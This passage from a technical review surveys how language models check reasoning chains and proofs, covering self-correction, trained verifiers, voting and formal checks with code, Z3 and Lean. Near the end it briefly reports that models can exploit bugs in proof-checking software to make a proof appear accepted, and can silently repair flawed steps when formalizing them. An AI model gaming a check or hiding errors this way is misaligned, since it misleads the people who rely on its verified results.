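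Another study found no sign that models defend their own drafts. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as writing everything in capitals. A program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed each draft. The models that had written the drafts, with their earlier conversation still in view, rejected 15.3% of these valid fixes, while models from other families rejected 20.4% (a difference of −5.1 points, 95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7).

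Differences in strictness could hide a modest bias, because rejection rates for the comparison models ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they judged. The result also provides little evidence about checking reasoning, because a model can recognize that an edit adds a missing keyword without finding an error in an argument.

### Earlier reasoning in view

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model's correction of an error depends on where the error appears. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. For example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

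Tsui defined the blind spot as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate when the error is in its own reply to its success rate when the error is in the user's message. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. A model would have a blind spot of that size if it reached the right answer in 80% of cases with the error in the user's message and 28.4% with it in its own reply (1 − 28.4/80). Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but did not use it.

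The experiment isolates the effect of position, but its errors came from other sources, and a model might never have made them itself. Tsui also looked at errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When he moved these into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A new conversation therefore helps a little with natural errors, but most of the failure must have another cause, such as missing knowledge.

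Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found that reviewing in a new session gave a similarly small benefit in finding errors planted in code, documents and presentation scripts. Reviews in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, against 27.1% for a single review in the original session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%. Starting a new conversation is sensible and takes little effort, but it doesn't make the verifier independent of the solver. Most tests of verifiers on reasoning chains already present the chain in a new prompt, so seeing the earlier conversation can't explain the verifiers' failures on those tests.

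### Training models to check themselves

Early results on self-correction were discouraging. As Guey and Bougault recount, Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models could get worse at reasoning problems when they revised their answers without outside information. Such revision still helps little when the model lacks a fact it needs. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), models drafted an answer, wrote questions to test it, answered them separately and then revised. Their error rate on one chemical property was 29.5%, only slightly below the 31.3% without this procedure, because they still lacked the reference value.

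But training reduces some self-checking failures. Chen and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve math problems or to judge their own solutions. They then tested how accurately the models judged solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
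| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to check their own work also helped them check another model's, so they weren't just learning to recognize their own habits. It made them about as good at solving problems as training on solving did. In the largest model, however, training on solving improved checking nearly as much as training on checking did. Chen and colleagues report only overall accuracy against the final answer, without separate rates for right and wrong solutions.

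A model can often find an error in its own solution when it sees a reference solution. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use this ability to train a verifier in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They give one copy of Qwen3-8B the reference and train a second copy to produce the same feedback without seeing it. This feedback is a richer training signal than a right-or-wrong label on the final answer, which doesn't show where an error is. They also reward the second copy for correct verdicts. At test time, the trained verifier criticizes a solution without a reference and the solver revises it, for up to 20 rounds.

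On math problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 32 attempts but less than 20% of the time, accuracy after the last round was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On science questions of similar difficulty for the model, the figures were 42.4% and 11.4%. Training the verifier only on verdicts helped little. When the researchers supplied the true verdicts and varied only the written feedback, the trained verifier's feedback still raised accuracy on the math problems by 3.2 points more than the untrained verifier's.

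The test problems differed from the training problems, so the verifier can't have improved only by memorizing the references. Some of its original weakness probably came from a lack of practice at checking rather than a lack of knowledge. But Wu and Raghunathan measured improvement in the final answers, so their results don't show how often the verifier correctly identifies the first error.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied self-checking to full proofs. When their model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that 76% depended on the quality of the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the model's assessment. The full reward therefore requires both a correct proof and an accurate assessment. The verifier scores proofs 0, 0.5 or 1.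 If a proof deserves 0.5, the model can earn at most 0.50 in total by rating it 1, but up to 0.62 by identifying the flaws and rating it 0.5.

The final model wrote and checked its own proofs, checking each one 64 times in the most intensive search. Expert graders judged that it solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and it typically identified real faults in its proofs of the others. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to check its own work usefully, even on hard proofs. A second model may still be needed, because every check could miss an error caused by a gap in knowledge that the solver and verifier share.

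## Splitting up and repeating the check

The same verifier can score quite differently depending on how an experimenter organizes the check. It can read the whole chain or one piece at a time, either once or repeatedly. Some arrangements help it find more errors, while others mainly make it stricter or more lenient.

### Asking for one index or for every label

Pandit and colleagues tested two ways of getting the index of the first error from 23 critics on Hard2Verify. They asked each critic for the index directly, and they also derived it from the critic's labels for every step. Balanced F1 was higher with the step labels for 12 critics and lower for 11. The table shows six of the critics, with rates calculated from the published averages.

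| Critic | Acceptance rate, index | Acceptance rate, labels | Localization rate, index | Localization rate, labels | Balanced F1, index | Balanced F1, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 85.7% | 62.7% | 67.7% | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 81.0% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.4% | 90.5% | 39.9% | 42.4% | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0% | 97.6% | 26.0% | 24.1% | 39.3 | 38.6 |
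| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1% | 97.6% | 30.4% | 20.3% | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 97.6% | 12.0% | 6.3% | 21.3 | 11.9 |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that labeling every step forces a model to inspect each one more closely. That fits GPT-5, which got better at both locating errors and accepting valid solutions. But Gemini located slightly fewer errors with the step labels, and its ten-point gain came entirely from accepting 34 of the 42 valid solutions instead of 22. All six critics became more lenient, which helped those that had been rejecting too many valid solutions and hurt Seed-OSS and GPT-4.1, which already accepted nearly everything. The better prompt therefore seems to depend on whether a critic tends to reject too much or accept too much, and a small set of labeled solutions is enough to determine this.

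### Showing one step at a time

In their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues also had verifiers check solutions one step at a time. They showed a verifier only the problem and the solution up to step k, and asked whether step k introduced the first error. They repeated this for every step and took the earliest flagged step as the location of the first error.

This worked worse than showing the whole solution. The average localization rate fell from 26.1% to 19.6%, and the share of errors missed completely rose from 38.3% to 42.2%. The verifiers couldn't see later steps, which can reveal a mistake in an earlier one, or the final answer, which can prompt a reader to look for an error if it seems strange. But the experiment also changed the question and the number of calls, so it can't show how much hiding the context mattered.

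Checking each step separately also gives a verifier more chances to raise a false alarm. Yeadon and colleagues warn that these false alarms can add up, but their averages imply that the verifiers passed about 65% of sound solutions whether or not they checked steps separately. The verifier most prone to false alarms, a DeepSeek model, flagged 82% of sound solutions when it checked steps separately and 92% when it didn't.

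The method takes a lot of compute because a ten-step solution needs ten calls, which together read 55 steps' worth of text instead of ten. It makes most sense when a verifier has to step in before the solution is finished, such as when it monitors an AI system at work. Reading in pieces doesn't always make checking worse. In Sun's small test on research-level proofs, checking one sentence at a time did slightly better than checking the whole proof at once.

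### Linking each step to its premises

Another approach is to show the verifier only the earlier statements that a step depends on. Ling and colleagues did this in 2023 with chains whose steps cited their own premises. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had a model identify each step's premises after an ordinary chain had been written.

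- Step 0: The garden is 4 m wide.
- Step 1: It is three times as long as it is wide, so it is 12 m long.
- Step 2: Fencing costs $5 per meter.
- Step 3: The perimeter is 2 × (4 + 12) = 34 m.
- Step 4: The fence costs 34 × 5 = $170.

The model first lists which earlier steps each step depends on. Step 3 depends on steps 0 and 1, and step 4 depends on steps 2 and 3. The model then checks each step's mathematics in isolation and checks whether the step follows logically from its premises. Step 3 fails because the perimeter is 32 m. Step 4 passes both checks, but a program that traces the dependencies marks it as inheriting an error because it depends on step 3.

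On grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 94.4% of the premises, and 85.9% of those it listed were correct. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about every pair of steps separately. For ten steps this takes 45 questions instead of about ten, and it made the models list too many premises.

The next table shows how often two models labeled steps correctly in grade-school solutions with wrong answers. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. When the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they found problems with five of its error labels.

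| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with an error of their own | Steps that inherit an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

The largest gains are in the last column, but the steps it covers don't matter for finding the first error, and the program can classify them with little extra work once it has the links. Accuracy on steps with an error of their own rose by 7 points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama. Some of this gain may come from the prompts, since the baseline used a single question with four categories, while the new method used separate questions about mathematics and logic.

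The method also caused more false alarms, particularly on harder problems. In MATH solutions with correct answers, accuracy per step fell from 98.6% to 91.8% for GPT-4o and from 96.2% to 77.9% for Llama. The method also needs about three calls per step instead of one.

### Separating different kinds of fault

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes and checks proofs of open research problems. While developing it, they found that a verifier asked to check everything at once often missed critical problems, so they used two verifiers that look for different kinds of fault. The first compares the statement proved with the original problem word by word, looks up every citation, and checks that the parts of the argument together cover the full claim. Only proofs that pass go to the second verifier, which checks each step. This order avoids a detailed check of a proof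 of the wrong theorem.

The verifiers, using GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. However, 17 proofs are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 16% among accepted proofs. An and colleagues did not measure how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid, or how well a single verifier would have done on the same proofs. The five projects that QED solved cost about $50 to $1,000 each, including writing the proofs.

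### Majority voting

The simplest way to repeat a check is to run it several times and keep the most common verdict. Voting removes occasional slips, but it also reinforces a verifier's usual mistakes. If the passes are independent and each flags a certain error 70% of the time, a majority of 15 passes will flag it 95% of the time, but if each flags it 30% of the time, a majority will flag it only 5% of the time.

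Pandit and colleagues tested voting with gpt-oss-20B at low reasoning effort. They had it label the steps of each Hard2Verify solution 32 times, drew between 4 and 16 of these runs at random, and took a majority vote on each step. Balanced F1 stayed close to the single-run score of 59.7, while one run at high effort scored 70.9.

They suggest that voting failed because a verifier has to work through the steps in order, so thinking more about each step helps more than several rushed readings. They did not test this, and voting did make the step labels in ScalePRM more accurate. A simpler explanation is that most of the model's runs missed many of the harder errors, so they outvoted the few runs that caught them. Measuring how often the model flagged each incorrect step would show whether this is right.

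A majority is only one possible cutoff. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, counted how many passes rejected a solution and chose the cutoff that caught the most flawed solutions while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. More passes soon stopped helping. When they increased the number of passes from 16 to 64 with gpt-oss-120b, the share of flawed solutions rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam competition problems and stayed at 35.6% on research-level proofs. Extra passes give a better estimate of how often the verifier would reject a solution, but they don't change that frequency.

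### Rejecting a proof if any pass objects

Pessimistic verification accepts a proof only if every pass accepts it, because a subtle error may be visible in only some of the passes. If each of eight independent passes has a 50% chance of finding an error, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 99.6%. But if each pass also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of valid proofs are accepted.

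Kong and colleagues added this rule to the verifier they had trained for AdvancedMathBench. The table compares their results with those expected if the passes were independent and all proofs of the same kind were equally hard to judge.

| | One pass | Eight passes, if independent | Eight passes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |
| Flawed proofs rejected | 77.0% | over 99.9% | 85.0% |

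The measured changes are far smaller in both directions, so the passes must be strongly correlated. A single pass rejected 18.6% of valid proofs, and at least one of eight passes rejected 20.6%. If the single-pass figure is the average over the same eight passes, valid proofs that were rejected at least once were rejected in about 90% of passes on average (18.6 / 20.6). The figure for flawed proofs is almost the same (77.0 / 85.0). The verifier mostly gave the same verdict on a proof from pass to pass, so repetition changed the outcome for only a few proofs.

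Correlation between the passes kept the rule from rejecting many valid proofs, but it also limited how many flawed ones the rule caught. All eight passes accepted 15% of the flawed proofs, and a few more passes would probably not catch most of these. The sizes of the changes are uncertain because the test had only 94 proofs, and the two-point loss in acceptance amounts to fewer than two proofs.

Other verifiers may wrongly reject valid proofs much more often. Nie and colleagues applied the rule to 16 passes by gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini on three sets of problems. It reliably kept wrong rejections of valid solutions within 5% in only one of the six combinations of model and problem set. Those models had no special training for the task, so their verdicts may vary more between passes, in which case each additional pass would add another chance of rejecting a valid proof. Anyone considering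 pessimistic verification should first measure how often repeated passes disagree on valid proofs. The rule takes up to eight times as much compute as one pass, though the verifier can stop at the first objection.

### Using different prompts

If identical passes repeat the same oversights, different instructions may work better. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, from April 2026, tested this with four open models on three sets of olympiad proofs. It also measured self-consistency, the share of proofs on which three runs with the same prompt all gave the same verdict. The open models were at most about 10 points behind GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in balanced accuracy, but up to 25 points behind in self-consistency. (Consistency alone is no sign of quality, since a verifier that accepts everything is perfectly consistent.)

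When gpt-oss-120b missed an error, it often repeated the flawed argument or silently supplied the missing justification. The researchers had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for prompts that would prevent this. One prompt makes use of the model's tendency to fill gaps by asking it to repair the proof, then reject the original if it needed repairs. With 12 prompts combined, gpt-oss-120b found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone.

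These prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of valid proofs, so the researchers ran a second search for a combination that works as a general verifier. The resulting method makes 12 calls per proof. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each have their own instructions, such as checking the conditions of every theorem or comparing what the proof establishes with what the problem requires. The method accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it.

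On ProofBench, one of the three sets, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than that of both frontier models. Its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The researchers had tuned the prompts only for gpt-oss-120b, so the gain carried over to a model they weren't tuned for.

Repetition can't explain all of the improvement. Running the best single prompt 12 times did worse in both accuracy and consistency, even with the cutoff chosen afterward to favor it. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as the ordinary prompt. Separate calls with different instructions probably make less correlated mistakes, an advantage the AdvancedMathBench verifier's eight passes lacked.

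The smaller models did not match the frontier models on every set. On the largest, gpt-oss-120b with the 12 calls still accepted 14% of flawed proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at high effort. The open models also had 12 calls and the frontier models only one, so the comparison shows that a cheaper model can reach a similar level with more calls, but a frontier model might also improve with the same prompts.

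### Proposing errors and then validating them

With most of these methods, a more thorough search for errors also flags more correct steps as errors. Nie and colleagues propose OSVerify, which separates the search from the decision and works in three stages.

1. A model splits the solution in half, then splits each half again, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces including the whole. For each piece, it lists possible errors with the full solution still in view.
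2. A validator receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or substantial, and repeats this 16 times.
3. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any proposed error receives. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen cutoff.

The idea is that judging a specific complaint is easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored a random flawed proof above a random valid one 68% of the time. When it judged specific complaints, it scored a random substantial error above a random minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the labels for the errors came from another model, GPT-6 Astra.

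The table shows the share of flawed solutions each method rejects when it may reject at most 5% of valid ones. Voting uses 16 votes per solution, and OSVerify uses 16 per proposed error.

| Model | Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Putnam | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
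| GPT-5-mini | Putnam | 58.1% | 82.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | Hard2Verify | 82.9% | 85.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | First Proof | 42.6% | 60.0% | not tested |

For the last column, Nie and colleagues trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors to tell substantial ones from the rest. This did not help on Hard2Verify. In most of the remaining flawed solutions, the first stage had not proposed the real error, so the validator could not confirm it.

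The benefit matters most when valid proofs are rare and experts must read everything that passes. If p is the share of proposed proofs that are valid, A the acceptance rate and R the rejection rate, the number of proofs an expert reads for each valid one found is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p × A)

Suppose 5% of proofs are valid and the verifier accepts 95% of those. Without any filter, the expert reads 20 proofs for each valid one. With the Putnam rejection rates for gpt-oss-120b, that number falls to 13.3 after voting and 6.9 after OSVerify.

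The results in the table are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each cutoff on the same solutions they tested. The sets are also small, and on two of them the 5% limit allows only one wrong rejection. To imitate real use, the researchers chose new cutoffs for gpt-oss-120b on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 2 of 50 valid test solutions and 45 of 58 flawed ones. Voting could meet the 5% limit only by accepting everything. With a 10% limit, voting rejected 17 of the flawed solutions and OSVerify rejected 47.

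Another weakness of the Putnam test is that differences in style could help a verifier tell valid solutions from flawed ones, since the valid ones are official solutions and models wrote all the flawed ones. The gains on Hard2Verify are smaller but more convincing on this point, because models wrote every solution in it.

OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per Hard2Verify solution, roughly half of them on validation. But extra computation doesn't seem to explain its lead. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution and the 5% limit, the best voting setting rejected 41.4% of flawed solutions, while the best OSVerify setting rejected 86.2%.

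Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed, though the main results held after corrections. In a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, it found an error that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed. This is good evidence that the method can find real errors in research papers. Its usefulness to a busy expert also depends on how many false errors it reports, which these cases don't measure.

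## Checking steps by translating them into code or formal logic

A language model that checks a step by reading it can misjudge it. The model can instead translate the step into code or a formal language for a program to check. The program applies fixed rules, so a false calculation won't pass just because it sounds plausible. But the program checks only the translation, which may not match the original step.

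### From a step to a verdict

The process has five stages.

1. Isolate one step of the chain.
2. State its premises and its claim.
3. Translate both into code or a formal language.
4. Run ordinary code, a logic solver or a proof assistant on the translation.
5. Attach the result to the original step.

There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened | What it shows about the step |
|---|---|---|
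| Proved | The program established that the claim follows from the premises | It is valid, if the translation is faithful |
| Refuted | The program found a counterexample or proved the opposite | It is invalid, if the translation is faithful |
| Undecided | The program found neither a proof nor a refutation | Very little |
| Failed translation | The model produced no usable formal version | Nothing |

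An undecided step may well be correct. *ProofGap* (2026), a benchmark for formal reasoning, gives three reasons why a formal check of a whole proof can fail: the argument is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the program that searches for a formal proof isn't good enough. It cites a study in which several models wrote many natural-language proofs that graders judged fully correct, but almost never proved the same problems formally.

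Undecided steps also make it harder to locate the first error. If a program refutes step 5 but can't determine whether step 3 is correct, the first error could be in either step.

### Calculations in code

Code is enough to check the simplest steps. For example, two lines of Python can test the equation cos 208° = cos(−28°) in step 2 of the earlier cosine solution.

```python
from math import cos, radians
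print(cos(radians(208)))   # about -0.883
print(cos(radians(-28)))   # about  0.883
```

The values have opposite signs, so the step is wrong. Steps 1 (cos 568° = cos 208°) and 3 (cos(−28°) = cos 28°) pass the same test, so step 2 is the first error.

Step 2 also relies on a false general rule, that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) for every angle. Testing individual angles can show that a rule like this is false, but can't prove that one holds for every angle. A single test could miss the error if it used θ = 90°, where both sides are 0.

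Code can run correctly and still pass an invalid step if it tests only the step's result. In the earlier example that simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both 6s, a program that checks whether the two fractions are equal passes the step. To catch the invalid method, the translation has to include the rule about striking out digits and test it on other fractions.

### Logical steps in a solver

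A solver such as Z3 looks for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic constraints all at once. To check a deductive step, the translator gives it the premises and the negation of the claim. Suppose every orchestra player under 18 pays half the membership fee, and Dora pays half. A step concludes that Dora is under 18. For Dora, the constraints are:

- If age < 18, then half = true. (the rule)
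- half = true. (the other premise)
- age ≥ 18. (the negated claim)

The solver finds that the constraints are satisfiable and can return an example, such as age = 18 and half = true. This is a countermodel because Dora could be 18 and pay half for some other reason. If the rule were instead that only players under 18 pay half, no values would satisfy all three constraints, and the solver would have proved the step.

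Z3 can also fail to decide. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) explains that Z3 returns "unknown" when its procedure is incomplete or runs out of time, and an error when it can't interpret the input.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies the Z3 solver to ordinary reasoning chains, which often leave premises unstated. A language model translates each step into formal logic, and the solver checks whether the earlier statements prove or contradict it. If they do neither, the model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver checks the step again. A step that still doesn't follow counts as ungrounded.

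In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the step to check is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and the step then follows.

The paper adds that the method would report a contradiction if the step had said "at most 15", but the solver would only find that claim unproved. The premise sets only an upper limit of 18, so a 14-year-old would satisfy both statements. A contradiction would also require a premise that sets a lower limit on Charlie's age. Even careful readers can misjudge what a set of formulas implies, which is a good reason to run the solver.

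Feng and colleagues tested the method on artificial rule problems (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the translator. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from their published rates.

| Test set | All chains passed | Right-answer chains passed | Wrong-answer chains passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among all chains |
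|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 56% | 11% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 26% | 22% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 17% | 10% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check is informative about whether a chain's answer is right on the artificial problems, but on the biomedical questions, chains with wrong answers passed almost as often as chains with right ones. Three quarters of the biomedical chains and 85% of the legal ones failed. Most passes depend on the added premises, without which the pass rates were 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. But adding premises weakens the check, because a bad step can pass if the model invents a premise that supports it. A second model rated between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

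A much larger share of steps can be checked when someone has already formalized the problem. In their study of human-written proofs, Ansari and Liza had formal versions of the premises, so the model only had to translate the steps. It produced a usable translation for 91% of them, and Z3 could check 86%. Most of the untranslated steps needed a term missing from the problem's formal vocabulary.

### What each tool can express

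| Tool | Suited to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Calculations and finite lists of cases | Testing examples can't prove a rule for infinitely many cases |
| Solver | Logical rules combined with arithmetic constraints | Many mathematical ideas don't fit its language, and some that do are too hard for it |
| Lean | General mathematics, including statements about all numbers or functions | Someone must find a formal proof, and the library must contain the definitions |

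Lean can express, for example, that an integer is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Code can test this for many integers, but a Lean proof covers all of them. Formalizing statements is harder in advanced mathematics. *AutoformBench* (2026) points out that even a short statement there can depend on definitions and results that take substantial work to formalize.

It makes sense to use the simplest tool that can settle a question. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) found that a model reviewer caught nearly all the structural defects they planted in diagrams of arguments, but also flagged 11 of 112 correct diagrams. A short program found every defect and raised no false alarms.

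### Lean checks of single steps

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check models' solutions to math problems one step at a time. GPT-4o translates each step into a Lean statement, and a smaller model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, tries up to 16 times to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, failed translation, proved, or translated but not proved. There is no "refuted" state, so the method can't distinguish a false step from a true one that the prover fails to prove.

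The prover succeeded on 81.2% of 30,809 translated statements, and on 72.3% of those about geometry. The unproved statements include an unknown number of false ones, so its success rate on true statements must be higher. Even so, requiring a proof of every step would be too strict. If a prover had an independent 81.2% chance of proving each sound step, it would prove every step of a sound ten-step chain only about 12% of the time.

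Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to turn the sequence of states into a score for the whole solution, and combined that score with a PRM's. They used the scores to pick the best of five solutions. On competition problems solved by Llama 3.1, the network alone picked a correct answer 55.1% of the time, the PRM alone 58.1%, and the combination 60.0%.

Part of this gain comes from combining two scores. Pairing the PRM with an ordinary reward model reached 59.6%. On solutions from each of the four models tested, Safe beat the best such pair by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Safe needs about four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM. These tests scored only final answers, so they don't show how well Safe locates errors.

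Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, directly measured how well their method locates errors. It splits each step into smaller units, each with its available assumptions and current goal. A model rates how suspicious each unit looks, and the method examines the earliest suspicious one and a few before it. SymPy, a Python algebra package, checks purely numerical claims. For other claims, a model writes a Lean statement, and another check scores whether it has the same meaning as the original. The model then tries to prove the statement if the claim looks true, or disprove it if the claim looks false.

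If the method finds neither a proof nor a refutation within ten minutes, it treats the result as inconclusive and doesn't count it against the step. When it finds good evidence of an error, it rechecks earlier units that it couldn't settle. Only 31.5% of units were candidates for formal checking, so most of the proof still depends on a model's reading.

The table gives exact accuracy on 350 olympiad-level proofs in algebra and number theory. GPT-4o wrote the proofs, and doctoral students in mathematics labeled them. A verdict counts as correct if the verifier accepts a valid proof or identifies the labeled first error.

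| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole proof once | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small units, checked only in words | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Full method | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Full method without small units | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Full method without the check of meaning | 70.9% | 70.9% |

The small model gained mostly from the smaller units, and the formal evidence added only about three points. GPT-5.4 gained little from the smaller units alone but eight points when the formal checks were added. Without the check that translations preserved the original meaning, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with formal evidence than when it read the proof once. Formal results therefore seem to help a strong model only when bad translations are filtered out.

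### When the program checks the wrong claim

A program's result applies to the original step only if the translation is faithful. Suppose a step reads "x² = 9, so x = 3." For real numbers this is false, since x could be −3, but a translation that declares x to be a natural number has a valid proof.

| Translation | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| If x = 3, then x² = 9. | It reverses the claim. |
| If x² = 9, then x is 3 or −3. | It weakens the claim. |
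| If x is a natural number and x² = 9, then x = 3. | It silently repairs the step by excluding −3. |
| If x² = 9 and x > 3, then x = 3. | No x meets both assumptions, so any conclusion follows. |

In every case, Lean would accept a correct proof of the translation, and the false step would pass. Code can have the same problem, so *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, uses a model to audit whether each Python checker still tests the original mathematical claim.

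Language models are especially prone to correcting errors silently when they formalize a step, because most formalization work rewards a version that compiles and has a proof. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking students' proofs that has to preserve errors, since repairing a flawed argument would hide the mistake from the student. The system translates the Lean version of each step back into ordinary language so students can see how it interpreted their work.

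Even when a claim is translated faithfully, a strong prover may prove it by a different route and miss a flaw in the original argument. If a proof derives b from a and then c from b, a Lean proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step was valid, so the translator has to isolate the step and fix its premises first. LeanSide also warns about large jumps, because a step can be formally valid and still leave out reasoning that the course requires.

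Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reduced these risks in their training data by having a model write the Lean proof and the explanations of its steps together, with each explanation matched to exactly one Lean step. They also instructed the model not to use one automated command to skip over several claims. But this method doesn't help with a chain of reasoning that someone else has already written in words.

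Automatic checks of whether a translation preserves meaning are far from reliable. When two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements from FaithSieve's records, they judged 20 unfaithful, and the method's own check had accepted 13 of those. Some added assumptions, some were trivially true, and some weakened the claim. The check accepted 118 statements, so it reduced the unfaithful share only from 15% to 11%. That improvement seems too small to explain the ten-point drop in accuracy without the check, unless the audited statements were unusual.

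Errors can also disappear before any formal translation. Wang and colleagues found that splitting proofs into smaller units did not preserve the first error in 7 of 50 audited proofs.

Lean itself is a much smaller source of doubt, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that models can exploit bugs in the surrounding software to make a proof appear accepted when it hasn't been properly checked.

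### Numerical and vacuity checks

Most tests of whether a translation is faithful rely on another language model, which may misread a formula in the same way as the translator. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, added mechanical checks while translating a large online reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. They checked separate statements rather than steps in reasoning chains, but translations of steps can fail in the same ways.

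Their method has three parts.

- In the semantic check, one model compares the Lean statement with the original. Another translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing its comments, and a judge compares the result with the original.
- In the numerical check, a program converts the Lean statement into calculations, picks points where it should hold, and compares the two sides.
- In the vacuity check, a program looks for statements that are trivially true or that follow from contradictory assumptions. It replaces the conclusion with an unrelated placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on what it was supposed to prove.

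The method accepts a statement only if no part of the method rejects it. The table compares the method with a single judgment by GPT-5.5 on three sets of statements with known labels.

| Statements | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Wrong among accepted, combined | Correct ones flagged, GPT-5.5 | Correct ones flagged, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
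| Graduate-level (Beyond Compilation) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate (ProofNet) | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combined method accepted fewer wrong statements but flagged many more that were labeled correct. Some of those labels were wrong. On the graduate-level set, experts confirmed defects in 61 flagged statements labeled "correct" and judged 35 others to be false alarms. Strictness doesn't fully explain why the method accepted fewer wrong statements. LeanScorer, another model-based judge, flagged 54.4% of the correct special-function statements, yet 10.8% of the statements it accepted were wrong.

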